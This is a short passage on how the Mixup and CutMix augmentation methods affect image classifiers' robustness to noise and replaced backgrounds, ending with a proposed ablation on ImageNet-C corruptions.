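Mixup helped with both noise and replaced backgrounds. CutMix helped with noise but raised the error by 4.47 points when another picture replaced the background, far more than the reported variation of about 0.3. This may be because a photograph with a replaced background resembles a CutMix picture. CutMix teaches a network to divide its answer between two pictures in proportion to their area, so a large background from another photograph could outweigh the object. Mixup also teaches a network to divide its answer, but in proportion to how strongly each picture shows through.

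To measure what Mixup and CutMix each contribute to the robustness of a current training recipe, researchers would need to remove one at a time, keep everything else fixed and report results for each ImageNet-C corruption separately. Chun and colleagues' results suggest running this test with and without label smoothing. When they used ShakeDrop, that choice alone changed CutMix's effect on mCE from almost nothing to a loss of three points.
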